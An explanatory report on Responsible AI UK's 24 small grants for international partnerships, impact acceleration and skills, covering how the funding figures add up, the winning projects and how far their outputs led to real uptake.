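# Responsible AI UK's grants for international partnerships, impact and skills

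## What Responsible AI UK is and how its smaller grants work

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a publicly funded British research programme on how to build, use and govern artificial intelligence without harming the people it affects. Its staff do their own research, and it also funds researchers at other universities. Most of the grant money went to three large "keystone" projects. RAi UK also made 24 much smaller awards in three streams. International partnership grants pay UK researchers to work with research organisations abroad, impact accelerator grants fund work to turn existing research into practice or policy, and skills grants fund open teaching materials on responsible AI.

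UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, pays for the programme. According to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, the money comes through the Technology Missions Fund, a £250 million pot for AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology, and through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI. The University of Southampton leads the programme, and Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of AI there, is its chief executive. Seven other universities take part: Queen's University Belfast, Swansea, Glasgow, University College London, Nottingham, King's College London and Cambridge.

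RAi UK grew out of a single UKRI funding call, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Teams had until 23 February 2023 to bid, and the winner had to start on 1 May 2023 and finish by 31 March 2028. RAi UK started on schedule, then held town hall meetings in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff to ask what it should fund. Its first annual report, *Vision to Reality*, credits these meetings with shaping its funding calls. That is plausible for the keystone call, which opened in November 2023, but less so for the small grants, since the impact call had already closed on 7 September, four days before the Belfast meeting.

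RAi UK divides its work among five teams, which it calls pillars: Research and Innovation; Skills; Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy; Equities; and Ecosystem Coordination. The Research and Innovation pillar manages the impact and international grants, and the Skills pillar manages the skills grants.

RAi UK treats "responsible AI" more as an approach than as a standard that a system could pass or fail. The University of Southampton's summary of the grant describes a "reflective, inclusive approach" that acknowledges AI's potential harms and reduces them for different kinds of society. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK impact accelerator round one*, the call for impact grants, adds that the people whose lives and jobs AI affects should be able to recognise its benefits and risks and help govern them. On that view, accurate diagnostic software in a hospital is not yet responsible if patients and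 staff have no say in how the hospital uses it.

Responsible AI is sometimes confused with responsible research and innovation, which is the practice of anticipating a technology's effects while people are still developing it, discussing them openly, and acting on what they learn. This practice applies to any field, from gene editing to batteries. UKRI wanted the new programme to define "responsible and trustworthy" AI early on, partly to distinguish the two ideas. RAi UK then made responsible research and innovation a condition of its grants, so a funded project must both address responsible AI and be carried out responsibly.

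### How £31 million became £35 million

UKRI and RAi UK put the size of the programme at £31 million in 2023 and later at £35 million. Neither figure is the amount UKRI pays in cash.

The reason is full economic cost, the whole cost of a research project including its share of buildings, administration and permanent staff. UKRI normally pays 80% of this, and the university pays the rest. The founding call offered one award of up to £25 million at that rate, which implies a full cost of up to £31.25 million. The University of Cambridge (2022), advertising the call to its physicists, gave the total budget as £31.2 million. So the £31 million headline figure is the full cost, of which UKRI pays about £25 million.

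UKRI committed a further £4 million when it announced the keystone projects. This almost certainly explains why RAi UK has since given its total as £35 million rather than £31 million, especially as the founding call had said up to £5 million more might be available. But the new total probably combines the full cost of the original programme with a cash sum. If the £4 million is cash, as UKRI's word "funding" suggests, UKRI's total contribution is £29 million and the full cost is nearer £36 million. UKRI itemised £1.4 million of the extra money, for two "satellite" projects, one on productivity and one on public voices in AI. It described the rest generally as support for those projects and the keystones.

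### The three streams compared

UKRI's *Responsible AI UK international partnerships* and the impact call set out the rules for the two streams that opened in 2023. The skills stream opened the following spring (RAi UK, 2024). The keystone row, from RAi UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023), is included for scale.

| Stream | Call opened | Announced budget | Award range | Awards made | Sum reported as awarded | Maximum length |
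|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact accelerator | 7 July 2023 | £1.5 million | £50,000–£300,000 | 7 | £1.8 million | 18 months |
| International partnership | 31 July 2023 | £1 million | £20,000–£100,000 | 11 | £300,000 (first round only) | 18 months |
| Skills | 15 April 2024 | £500,000 | £20,000–£100,000 | 6 | £500,000 | Began September 2024, finished by end of 2025 |
| Keystone | 30 November 2023 | £10 million | £2 million–£3.5 million | 3 | £10.5 million | 47 months |

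University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023) lists a total of £1.8 million for the seven impact projects, £300,000 more than the call had announced. RAi UK may have exceeded its budget because it liked the applications. Or the £1.8 million may again be the full economic cost, in which case RAi UK paid £1.44 million and stayed within its budget.

Other totals make the overspend more likely. RAi UK put its first-year research awards at £14.6 million. Subtracting £10.5 million for the keystones and £1.4 million for the satellites leaves £2.7 million for the impact and international grants together. If the impact projects got £1.8 million in cash, the eleven international ones shared about £0.9 million, just inside their budget. If the impact projects got only £1.44 million, the international ones shared £1.26 million, which is more than the £1.1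 million that eleven awards at the £100,000 maximum would total. These figures are rounded, but £0.9 million is a fair estimate for the international stream.

On that reading, the average impact grant was about £257,000 and the average international grant about £82,000 (or £91,000 based on the announced budget). The University of Southampton's *Funding to improve AI skills among schoolchildren and underserved communities* (2024) reports that the six skills projects shared £500,000, an average of £83,000 each. That is very roughly enough to employ one researcher for a year, including overheads. The average keystone project received £3.5 million, more than all 24 small grants combined.

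The announced budgets of the three streams total £3 million, or 12% of UKRI's original £25 million. The sums awarded come to about £3.2 million, or 13%. If UKRI's extra £4 million counts as cash, the shares fall to 10% and 11%. Dividing by the £35 million headline figure gives about 9%, but that understates the small grants' share because it compares cash with full cost.

RAi UK has since continued to make small awards. It backed three Enterprise Fellows, researchers trying to turn their work into companies. In January 2026 it announced 11 Collaboration Grants worth close to £200,000 in total (RAi UK, 2026). It was still opening calls in September 2026, including one on evaluating AI tools in science and engineering.

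### Who can lead, and who pays

The calls shared most of their rules. The lead applicant had to be a lecturer or above, or hold a comparably secure post, at a UK research organisation, usually a university. Companies, charities and public bodies could join as partners. The international call barred them from leading, while the impact call listed them as eligible, subject to restrictions. RAi UK's own investigators could advise or join a project but could not lead one or charge their time to it. Dates were fixed, with no extensions. Every impact or international team had to send RAi UK a final report on outcomes and impact within a month of finishing.

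Reviewers and a panel of experts scored the applications. In both 2023 calls, the result depended partly on how applicants would build responsible innovation into the project and what thought they had given to equality, diversity and inclusion. These criteria ranked below the quality of the proposal, and they had a lower weighting in the international call than in the impact call. Scores on them reflected applicants' plans, since the projects had not yet started. RAi UK counted more than 370 applications for its research schemes and funded 23 projects, about one in sixteen.

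Under the 80% rule, if a project has a full economic cost of £100,000, RAi UK pays £80,000 and the university finds £20,000. The same project can therefore be described as a "£100,000 project" or an "£80,000 grant". Suppose £55,000 of the cost is new spending on a researcher's salary, travel and a workshop. The other £45,000 is the project's share of things the university already pays for, such as the lead academic's time, the building and the finance office. The grant covers all the new spending and £25,000 of the existing costs, and the university covers the remaining £20,000.

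Under the impact call, RAi UK could pay in full for the time of a co-lead from abroad or from outside academia, so £10,000 of such time in this project would raise the grant from £80,000 to £82,000. In its contract for later small grants, RAi UK (2025) made the university "wholly responsible" for the 20% and for any other costs that came up, and agreed to pay only after the work was complete. If the same project had an £80,000 grant on those terms and ended up costing £105,000, the university would have to pay £25,000.

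### Output, uptake and outcome

A grant can succeed in several senses, and funders' reports tend not to distinguish them. In a hypothetical case, a university team receives a small grant and writes a checklist for council officers who buy software that ranks applicants for social housing.

The checklist is an **output**, something the project produced, and so is the workshop where the team presents it to forty officers. **Uptake** begins when somebody outside the project uses an output, for example when three councils write the checklist into their purchasing rules. Downloads would be weak evidence of uptake, since a person can download a document and never open it. An **outcome** is a change that uptake brings about. For example, one of the councils uses the checklist and finds that its software has been marking down disabled applicants. It makes the supplier fix the software, and fewer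 disabled people wrongly miss out on a home.

Each step needs different evidence. A copy of the checklist proves the output, while proving uptake needs a record from the councils. Showing the outcome requires comparing housing decisions before and after the checklist was used, or between councils that did and did not use it, and ruling out other reasons for the difference. This work can easily cost more than a small grant, and much of it has to be done after the grant ends.

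### Results recorded for the whole programme

RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives the fullest count of results, using data from Researchfish, an online system where grant holders enter their own results. By August 2025, grant holders had entered 157 publications, 432 engagement activities, 103 collaborations, 14 artistic and technical products, 36 cases of influence on policy and £1.9 million of further funding.

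In his foreword to the same report, Ramchurn estimates that follow-on funding came to "at least £3 million". This is £1.1 million more than the Researchfish figure, which may be because his estimate includes "other research grants and activities", while Researchfish holds only what grant holders had entered by August. Only the Researchfish figure is backed by a record.

Most of these entries are outputs. Influence on policy is uptake at best, and can range from a citation in a government document to a change in the rules. Further funding shows that another funder found the work promising, but not whether the work affected councils or housing applicants.

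The totals also don't separate out what the small grants contributed, because they cover the whole programme, including the keystones and RAi UK's own researchers. Dividing the publications by funding or by number of projects would be a poor guide, since a skills project might make a picture book where a keystone team writes ten papers. The small grants had about 21% of the money in the first 29 awards, which would give them 33 of the 157 publications, but they were 24 of the 29 awards, which would give them 130. In August 2025 the keystone projects were about a third of the way through, and the last international grants had only just reached their 18-month limit, too soon for much uptake to show.

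UKRI's founding call did include a review of the programme in its second year, but this was meant to settle the plan of activities for the remaining three years, not to measure what earlier grants had changed. A proper evaluation would also need to define success. UKRI wanted its investment to lead to, among other things, wider acceptance of AI and faster adoption by businesses and consumers. A council that reads the housing checklist and decides not to buy the software may well be practising responsible AI, but its decision would count against the programme on adoption.

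## Partnerships with researchers overseas

In its call for international partnership grants, RAi UK (2023) asked for links with leading research centres abroad (universities, public research bodies and publicly funded institutes). The links could be new or existing, and RAi UK was particularly interested in ones that joined whole institutes or national programmes. In its first annual report, RAi UK described these as partnerships with a "centre-to-centre" feel that could carry on after the grant ended. Carrying on is the hardest condition to meet, because a small grant can pay for a good workshop without leading to any further work together.

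### Rules of the 2023 call

Teams could apply for £20,000 to £100,000 at one of three monthly deadlines from September to November 2023, so those with a finished plan could apply early and others had time to develop one with their partners. For the first deadline, teams had to register by the end of August, a month after the call came out.

Besides the quality of the research, the panel gave most weight to "fit", which covered what the partnership would add to UK research, what the overseas partner would contribute and whether the UK team had worked together before. No criterion addressed what the overseas partner would gain, and none directly addressed how the partnership would continue after the grant ended.

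Applicants also had to complete a security checklist on their overseas partners. The UK's national security and cyber security agencies drew up the checklist to protect sensitive research. Some answers meant the university had to decide whether to go ahead. RAi UK could turn down a project if reviewers had security concerns.

The funding rules were strict for work that depends on visas, ethics approval and other people's term dates. Spending had to stay within 5% of the plan, so a team with an £80,000 budget could overspend or underspend by at most £4,000. Projects had to start by 1 February 2024, but RAi UK's pages give 1 March as the start date for two of them, For the FATES of Africa and MusicRAI. No extensions were allowed and both still ended on 31 July 2025, so they seem to have lost a month.

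### What overseas partners could receive

The call contradicts itself on whether the grant can pay for overseas researchers. One passage says international researchers can join as co-investigators or advisers but cannot charge their costs to the grant. Another limits the combined cost of co-leads from overseas universities and from UK organisations outside academia to 30% of the project's full cost. Including overseas co-leads in that limit makes little sense if the grant cannot cover their costs. UKRI's published version of the call contains the same contradiction. The limit may have been carried over from the impact call, which let RAi UK pay for overseas co-leads' time.

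Overseas partners could claim travel and living costs for project meetings. They could also spend up to 12 months in the UK as visiting researchers, with support that might include part of their salary. In return, RAi UK expected them to contribute money, staff time or facilities, and they could count funding they already had. If the rules are read strictly, a researcher in Pretoria could get funding for a flight to Southampton and perhaps some pay while there, but nothing for work done in Pretoria.

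### The competition and the 11 winners

More than 40 UK universities and other organisations sent in 78 proposals, which named partners in 45 countries. RAi UK funded 11, or 14%. These were much better odds than in its other research schemes, which together funded about one application in 24. The winners, as RAi UK lists them, were:

| Project | UK lead | Main research partners abroad | Subject |
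|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINOS | Radu Calinescu, York | University of Toronto | AI that respects human norms when things go wrong |
| For the FATES of Africa | Nora McIntyre, Southampton | University of South Africa; Stockholm University | Online learning in sub-Saharan Africa |
| MusicRAI | Nick Bryan-Kinns, University of the Arts London | Researchers in six countries | Bias in AI music |
| TAS Hub and Good Systems | Helena Webb, Nottingham | University of Texas at Austin | Links between two AI programmes |
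| Robots in Public | Stuart Reeves, Nottingham | Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute | How people react to robots in the street |
| AI in safety-critical systems | Jennifer Williams, Southampton | George Washington University; Australian National University | Gaps in safety regulation |
| RAI4MH | Rafael Mestre, Southampton | Northeastern University, US | Bias in AI for mental health |
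| Electoral oversight | Sam Power, Sussex | Johns Hopkins University | AI tools for election regulators |
| Transparency toolkits | John Downer, Bristol | University of Antwerp | Helping small firms follow transparency law |
| Ethical AI in healthcare | Raquel Iniesta, King's College London | Open University of Catalonia | The human role in clinical AI |
| Responsible AI in Latin America | Nestor Castaneda, University College London | National Center for Artificial Intelligence, Chile | AI policy in countries that import the technology |

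Seven of the 11 leads work at universities that belong to RAi UK. The rules allowed this because they barred only RAi UK's own investigators from leading. These universities are large and have many AI researchers, so they may have submitted more bids.

RAi UK counts partners in 11 countries: the US, Canada, Chile, Sweden, Belgium, Estonia, Spain, South Africa, China, the Philippines and Australia. China, Estonia and the Philippines are on the list only because of MusicRAI. The list leaves out Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the FATES team also had partners, probably because those partners were not research organisations. Eight of the 11 are rich countries, and the other three (South Africa, China and the Philippines) are middle-income.

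### Four partnerships in practice

*DOMINOS* is about machines that have to change their behaviour when something goes wrong, such as a home-help robot whose camera fails. The robot may cope in a way people find unacceptable. Calinescu, Marsso and Standen describe the goal as keeping such systems within social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural ("SLEEC") norms.

To do this, the researchers first ask people who know the setting, such as carers and patients, how the robot should behave. They write the answers as rules precise enough for software to check. For example, one rule might require the robot to call for help if its owner falls, while another forbids it to contact anyone without the owner's consent. If the owner is unconscious, the robot can't obey both, so somebody has to add an exception. Once the rules are consistent, the researchers can check whether the robot's design follows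 them, including after a disruption.

The team's example cases cover emergency-department triage, help at home and forest health, and are online for anyone to use. The team also taught its methods at a leading software engineering conference in 2025. RAi UK credits the project with a Distinguished Paper Award at the same conference in April 2024, but that was only about two months into the grant, so the paper must report work done before the grant began.

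The best evidence of uptake is that the work informed a guide to verifying autonomous systems from the IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, though Calinescu was a founding member of the group working on the guide. The research is also being used on a robot for breast screening. The team started a workshop on requirements for trustworthy AI that is meant to run every year, which gives York and Toronto a reason to keep meeting.

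**For the FATES of Africa** started from the problem that online learning often widens the educational gaps it is supposed to close. FATES stands for fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics and safety. The partners drew up a list of topics together, then took it to students in Kenya to check that it made sense to them. O'Riordan's *Listening to EdTech users* describes workshops in and around Nairobi that also included teachers, community members and policymakers. The team then consulted people in East, West, Central and Southern Africa, mostly online.

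The main output was a toolkit to guide decisions about AI in online learning, from the first idea to large-scale use. RAi UK reported in 2025 that the toolkit existed as a PDF and an app, with a web version due by the end of the year. Whizz Education, a company that sells online maths tuition, could help bring it into classrooms. The company's *Co-Developing Responsible AI for Online Learning Across Africa* describes its contribution as technology, contacts with schools and practical know-how. But Whizz Education was a partner from the start, so its use of the toolkit would not show demand from outside the project.

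The collaboration spread through two exchanges with Rhodes University in South Africa, one in each country, and the team applied for two further grants, according to RAi UK's *For the FATES of Africa*. The applications are evidence that the partners wanted to continue, but not that they secured funding.

**MusicRAI** tackled bias in AI music systems, most of which are trained on huge collections dominated by Western classical and pop music and so handle other traditions badly. The team promoted small models that can learn from small datasets, which a musician in a neglected genre might be able to put together. It held a workshop for more than 100 people in July 2024 and funded three artistic projects. One used the voices of queer and trans people, one drew on traditional Korean music, and one broke complex rhythms down into rules that a computer could follow.

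The team also built the Model Explorer, an online library of small and open music models, and launched it in July 2025. RAi UK's *Music RAI* puts its traffic at more than 86,000 visitors a month, which is a lot for such a specialised site and may include automated traffic. The figure also doesn't show how many visitors made music with a model. Musicians releasing work made with models they found there would be a better sign of the library's use.

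MusicRAI also fits the "centre-to-centre" idea least well. Its academics came from several countries, but its named partner organisations were music technology businesses, three from the UK and one from Germany. It built a community of individuals, which can also outlast a grant but depends more on its members staying interested.

**The link with Good Systems**, an AI ethics programme at the University of Texas at Austin, renewed its earlier partnership with Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, which Ramchurn directed before and alongside RAi UK. The Urban Information Lab (2022), a research group in Texas, reported that two of its members attended a TAS Hub workshop in Washington that also involved Johns Hopkins University. One of them, Arya Farahi, later joined the team for the 2024 partnership. Johns Hopkins became the partner in the elections project, which also built on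 earlier TAS Hub work.

With the new grant, the team held a workshop in Austin in March 2024 on robots in public places. In July, 15 people spent a week in Matlock Bath, Derbyshire, planning projects on AI and unequal access to healthcare. The University of Missouri, which was also involved, ran a workshop on responsible AI in health research in 2025, and RAi UK lists the resulting paper under this grant. So the network was still running a year later, with some activity outside Austin and the TAS Hub.

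This partnership is the closest match to RAi UK's definition, partly because much of it already existed. Its future depends on the two programmes, neither of which is permanent. RAi UK's funding ends in March 2028, and UT Austin's *Good Systems* describes an eight-year research effort that is trying to become a lasting centre.

Research in one of the other projects continued outside the partnership. Feedback on the transparency toolkit led a researcher in Bristol to develop a software tool instead, but according to RAi UK's *Transparency Regulation Toolkits for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, he did so with a consultant, Marie Oldfield, rather than with the partners in Antwerp. The Robots in Public findings were used only within the partnership, in a Swedish policy document published by the project's own Swedish partner.

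### Who sets the agenda

Under the 2023 rules, a UK organisation led every project and held the money. This matters little in York's partnership with Toronto, which has plenty of its own funding, but it matters more when the partners are in poorer countries and the research is about people who live there.

RAi UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025) is a white paper based on a workshop with project teams, including those from FATES and the Latin American network. It argues that AI is developed in a few places, mostly by large technology companies for their own purposes, and that poorer countries then become "regulation takers" as well as technology takers, copying rules written for Europe or the US. In the teams' experience, tools and rules moved directly from one setting to another often failed or made inequality worse. This evidence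 comes from people describing their own projects, so it can't show how often such transfers fail.

The white paper recommends letting local people define their own involvement and researching "questions they ask". FATES met this standard fairly well but not fully. African partners helped to choose the topics and Kenyan students could object to them, but the five principles in the project's name were already part of the plan. Working through local organisations doesn't guarantee that local people have this say either. The white paper points out that these organisations have to live with local hierarchies and may not want to challenge them for a research project.

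As an alternative, it describes Artificial Intelligence for Development, a programme backed by the UK's foreign office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The programme links African universities directly with their own governments, partly to make them less dependent on foreign partners. It has led to continuing policy work in Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. The money still comes from abroad, but local institutions lead more of the work.

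There is still a reasonable case for UK-led funding. The money came from a British research budget, and the call did not require projects to meet the rules for overseas aid. UKRI already has agreements and audit arrangements with UK universities. Setting these up with a new institution overseas could use up much of an £80,000 grant. A single lead also makes it simple to establish who is legally responsible if the money goes missing.

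But this is an argument for a UK organisation holding the contract, not for leaving an African co-lead unpaid or giving the panel no criterion for what the partner country would gain. RAi UK could have paid the co-lead and added that criterion without giving up control of the money.

### India, Europe and the Ambassadors Council

RAi UK tried a more equal arrangement in India. In September 2024 it held a four-day "sandpit" with the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. A sandpit is an intensive workshop where researchers who may never have met form teams and design projects together. RAi UK planned it for more than 30 people, mostly early in their careers. Because the projects didn't exist beforehand, the Indian researchers could help choose the research questions.

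Two joint research projects followed. One, Off-grid AI Deployments, is developing AI that recognises images and sounds in places where power and internet connections keep cutting out. The team plans to let communities decide what to use the AI for, collect their own data and update the models themselves. The team was doing fieldwork in India in June 2025.

In Europe, RAi UK joined the European Trustworthy AI Association, which Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales founded to develop open-source tools and methods for AI that is safe and complies with regulation. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025) describes an earlier event that RAi UK worked on with Confiance.ai, a French programme in the same field. RAi UK's work with the association includes a seminar series and a joint white paper. Here the risk to RAi UK's independence comes from industry, since the association's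 founders are large companies that build or buy the systems in question.

The International Ambassadors Council is the broadest of these efforts and has produced the least so far. RAi UK had planned such a council since its first year, and launched it in October 2025 under Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK government's Office for AI. Its first sessions included people from China, Australia, the US and India. They favoured making different countries' frameworks work together over imposing a single one, which fits the white paper's argument better than their call for a global network "led by RAi UK".

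RAi UK said that the council would meet in Delhi in February 2026 to work on a roadmap, set up a group to write white papers and settle its global agenda. Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February. King's College London's *Global spotlight on King's AI expertise at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Caitlin Bentley, deputy chair of RAi UK's Skills pillar, presented research and teaching materials there. She was representing King's, so her visit is not evidence that the council met, and it is unclear whether the council produced the roadmap or set up the group.

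## Turning research into practice and policy

The partnership grants funded collaboration between researchers, while the impact accelerator grants paid researchers to work with people who might use their findings, such as police officers, software managers and the committees that write technical standards.

"Impact acceleration" means getting existing research used outside universities sooner. In the 2023 call, UKRI required projects to build on existing research and to have an impact before the grant ended, or show strong potential for one soon afterwards. Teams could still make new things, such as datasets or software tools, if these would help organisations adopt AI responsibly, but a new theory of fairness would not have been enough on its own.

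### What the call paid for

RAi UK paid 80% of each project's full economic cost, up to £300,000, so a project could cost at most £375,000. Projects had to start by 1 November 2023 and could run for 18 months, so the last would finish around the end of April 2025. A grant could pay for a staff exchange, a software engineer, a prototype built with a company or charity, or a postdoctoral researcher to spend six months in a partner organisation.

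Reviewers gave most weight to the quality of the plan, including its potential to change something outside academia. They also looked for at least one named non-academic partner, evidence that partners had helped design the project, and a contribution from partners in money or in kind.

RAi UK hoped to fund at least one project for each of eight types of impact, from legal to environmental. With only five to ten grants on offer, some projects would probably have to count towards several types. Teams could tick as many types as they liked on the application form, the *Impact Accelerator IMPACT Proposal Form*. The form had sections for aims, milestones and planned outputs, but none for how the team would measure its impact, although the grant conditions mentioned monitoring and evaluation.

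RAi UK lists these seven winners:

| Project | Lead | What the team set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Andrew McStay, Bangor | Write standards for AI that emulates empathy |
| AI Equality by Design | Karen Yeung, Birmingham | Get protection against discrimination into European AI standards |
| RAKE | Marina Jirotka, Oxford | Build responsible innovation into how organisations develop AI |
| AIPAS | Babak Akhgar, Sheffield Hallam | Give police forces practical ways to account for their use of AI |
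| SAGE-RAI | John Domingue, Open University | Use generative AI for tutoring and feedback |
| Amplify | Simon Robinson, Swansea | Spread a speech recognition toolkit for neglected languages |
| RAISE | Bernd Stahl, Nottingham | Guide small firms in the UK and Africa on generative AI |

AI Equality by Design stretches the definition a little, because Yeung's team planned to develop the theory as well as apply it.

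### Standards for artificial empathy

AEGIS dealt with systems that detect signs of a person's feelings in a face, a voice or typed words, and respond as if they understood. In a question-and-answer piece for the IEEE, McStay separates strong empathy from weak. Someone lost in a building just before a meeting feels mild panic. A passer-by who knows that feeling may recognise it and want to help, which is strong empathy. A machine can detect the signs and give good directions without having felt anything, which is weak empathy. McStay does not object to weak empathy itself, but he worries about people mistaking it for strong empathy, and about systems that simulate care to collect personal data.

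According to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), AEGIS led to the completion and publication of IEEE 7014, a standard on emulated empathy, but the dates make that hard to accept. IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024) received its go-ahead in June 2019 and final approval on 20 May 2024. The impact call closed in September 2023, so AEGIS can have overlapped with at most the last eight months of that five-year process. Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021) describes two years of work by the standard's drafting group before RAi UK existed. Ben Bland, not McStay, chaired that group.

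AEGIS also planned workshops with experts in Japan. An IEEE white paper describes two workshops in Tokyo that fit the plan, but they took place in June 2024, after the IEEE had approved the text. AEGIS originally promised to help advance this standard and write a further document for Japan and similar regions, which was more modest than the later claim.

AEGIS has a much stronger claim to credit for that further document, IEEE 7014.1, although the document turned out to be international and to cover AI companions and assistants. *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) shows that IEEE authorised the work in March 2024, during the grant, with McStay as chair. IEEE approved the result in February 2026 and published it on 12 June. *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, from McStay's Emotional AI Lab, counts about 70 contributors and 29 recommendations.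 For instance, developers should make clear that users are talking to a machine and should not use flattery to keep them talking. The recommendations also cover "ghostbots", which imitate people who have died.

Companies don't have to follow 7014.1, which is finished and free to read, and the Emotional AI Lab names none that do. The lab hopes regulators and courts will cite it as evidence of what reasonable design looks like, which would give companies a reason to take it seriously. Canadian regulators have already commissioned a report from the AEGIS team on children and emotional AI, which suggests some demand from regulators.

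RAi UK praises the project for scheduling meetings across time zones so that people around the world could contribute. But in 2024 McStay described time zones as a fairness problem, because only very committed volunteers join calls at "ungodly hours". He wanted the IEEE to let members work and vote without attending live.

### Equality law in European standards

AI Equality by Design focused on standards with more legal force. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The committee's wording can therefore determine what companies have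 to do in practice about discrimination.

Yeung's team represented Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies, in the drafting. RAi UK reports that the team secured provisions on fundamental rights in risk management, quality management, the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, and data governance. The project also aimed to teach equality bodies how to argue for safeguards in AI systems, and to train British technology firms in equality law.

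In late 2025 the standards were still drafts, and RAi UK made its claim conditional on the published versions keeping these provisions. Committees can change or remove wording in later rounds of comments and votes. If the provisions survive, they could be the most far-reaching result of the seven grants, because they would affect companies across Europe that had never heard of the project. Otherwise, the main result will be greater knowledge among equality bodies and some firms.

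### RAKE's trial at Kainos

RAKE tried to change how a company works day to day. Its main trial was at Kainos, a multinational that builds digital services for clients. Kainos develops software in short cycles, a method called Agile, and its delivery managers keep each project on track.

The trial lasted four months. The researchers first surveyed delivery managers on what they understood by responsible innovation, then ran introductory workshops. For the next eight weeks, the managers used sets of prompt and practice cards in their ordinary work with clients and reported back every week. They then gave their views on the approach in a follow-up survey. The researchers also learned how Agile teams and public-sector software projects operate.

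RAi UK concludes that RAKE "proves that responsible innovation enhances rather than hinders commercial development", but the trial can't prove that because it covered one company, apparently had no comparison group, and relied on managers' own reports. To show a commercial benefit, the researchers would have needed to compare costs, delays or client satisfaction between projects that used the cards and similar ones that didn't. RAi UK also doesn't give the survey scores, so it is unclear how much the managers' understanding improved or whether they liked the cards.

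The trial suggests that managers can fit the cards into normal working cycles without a separate ethics process. The researchers gave their findings to Kainos to help it prototype a responsible innovation tool, which would extend the software its managers already use. If managers across the company were still using that tool a year later, that would be good evidence of uptake.

The University of Oxford's *Responsible AI UK funds work on Responsible Innovation* names funders, doctoral training centres and university spinouts among the groups that RAKE planned to work with, and lists ten partner organisations, but Kainos is the only partner whose results RAi UK describes in any detail.

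### AIPAS and the police

Police forces have to justify their use of AI to the public and the courts, but the principle of accountability gives little guidance to an officer deciding whether to buy a facial recognition system. AIPAS tried to turn that principle into a procedure. The team consulted specialists in forensics, counterterrorism, organised crime and child sexual exploitation, and ran large public consultations across the UK. RAi UK reports that the public supports police use of AI and has clear expectations about responsible use. It doesn't say how many people took part or how the team chose them, so this finding should be treated with some caution.

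This work produced 12 accountability principles, a step-by-step guide that applies to any type of AI, and a software tool for assessing a system throughout its life, from design and purchase to everyday use. Checking at the purchase stage matters because a force can still reject the system or ask for changes before it signs a contract.

In May 2025 the team presented the toolkit to Abena Oppong-Asare, then a minister in the Cabinet Office, who started discussions with other ministers about adopting it. Later that year, five of the UK's 45 regional police forces were reviewing the guidance. RAi UK doesn't name them, but they may include Humberside Police and London's Metropolitan Police, which were partners from the beginning, so as few as three may be from outside the project.

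A police force that reviews the guidance might not adopt it, because it might decide that its existing rules are good enough. Adoption would mean, for example, that nobody in the force could buy an AI system without completing the assessment. Even then, showing that the assessment made a difference would require records of purchases that the force changed or cancelled. RAi UK also mentions the project's regular columns, which it says reach more than three million readers. That figure is presumably the readership of the publications they appear in, and few of those readers will be choosing software for the police.

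### SAGE-RAI, Amplify and RAISE

**SAGE-RAI** tested AI-guided learning against traditional methods with real learners and built an open-source tutoring platform. The Open University and the Open Data Institute, which ran the project together, have adopted its work, and some of it is now in embed-js, a software library that outside developers can use. The institute also won funding with Mexican authorities to apply the project's framework to an AI tool for visitors to the 2026 World Cup.

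**Amplify** built on three years of work with communities whose languages have too little recorded speech for ordinary speech recognition. The team improved its UnMute toolkit, launched it in Guwahati, India, and set up training so that local people could run it and control their own data.

**RAISE** drew on two EU-funded ethics projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, to write guidance on generative AI for small and medium-sized firms. It designed and tested the guidance with one such firm, Trilateral Research. The firm already specialised in socially responsible AI, so it was probably easier to help than most.

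### How much credit a grant deserves

When a grant speeds up existing work, it accounts for only some of the results. Suppose a police toolkit would have reached forces in 2028 without a grant, and reached them in 2026 with one. The grant's impact is the two extra years of use, plus any improvements it paid for, since forces would have had the original version from 2028 anyway.

By that measure, AEGIS deserves little credit for IEEE 7014, which would almost certainly have been published without it. It deserves more for IEEE 7014.1, which began during the grant under the grant holder's leadership, though dozens of volunteers shared the work and final approval came about nine months after the funding must have ended.

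Speed can matter far more when there is a deadline. Once a standards committee has finished its text, a good proposal on discrimination may have to wait years for the next revision. A grant that lets an equality lawyer take part in the drafting could deserve most of the credit for any of the lawyer's proposals that the committee accepts.

This is also the best argument for public funding. Large technology companies pay staff to attend years of committee meetings because they expect to gain from the result. Equality bodies have far less money, and universities tend to reward academics for publishing papers rather than for negotiating draft clauses. Guidance for police forces has a similar problem, because the people it protects are not the ones who would buy it.

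The argument is weaker where the partner can pay. Kainos stood to gain from better working methods and could have hired the researchers itself. RAi UK would presumably answer that other companies can use the cards too, and the impact call did expect projects to follow open-source and open-data guidelines. Choosing projects that are already close to success also carries a risk. Their results look good in an annual report, but more of them would have happened without the money. A funder could reduce this risk by asking partners at the start what they would do if the bid failed, then checking what happened to the bids it rejected.

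### From using research to founding companies

In October 2024 RAi UK opened a call for Enterprise Fellowships, for academics who wanted to turn their research into a business. It offered each fellow up to £100,000 over 12 to 18 months, without taking a share in the company, and the Royal Academy of Engineering offered workspace in London and help finding mentors.

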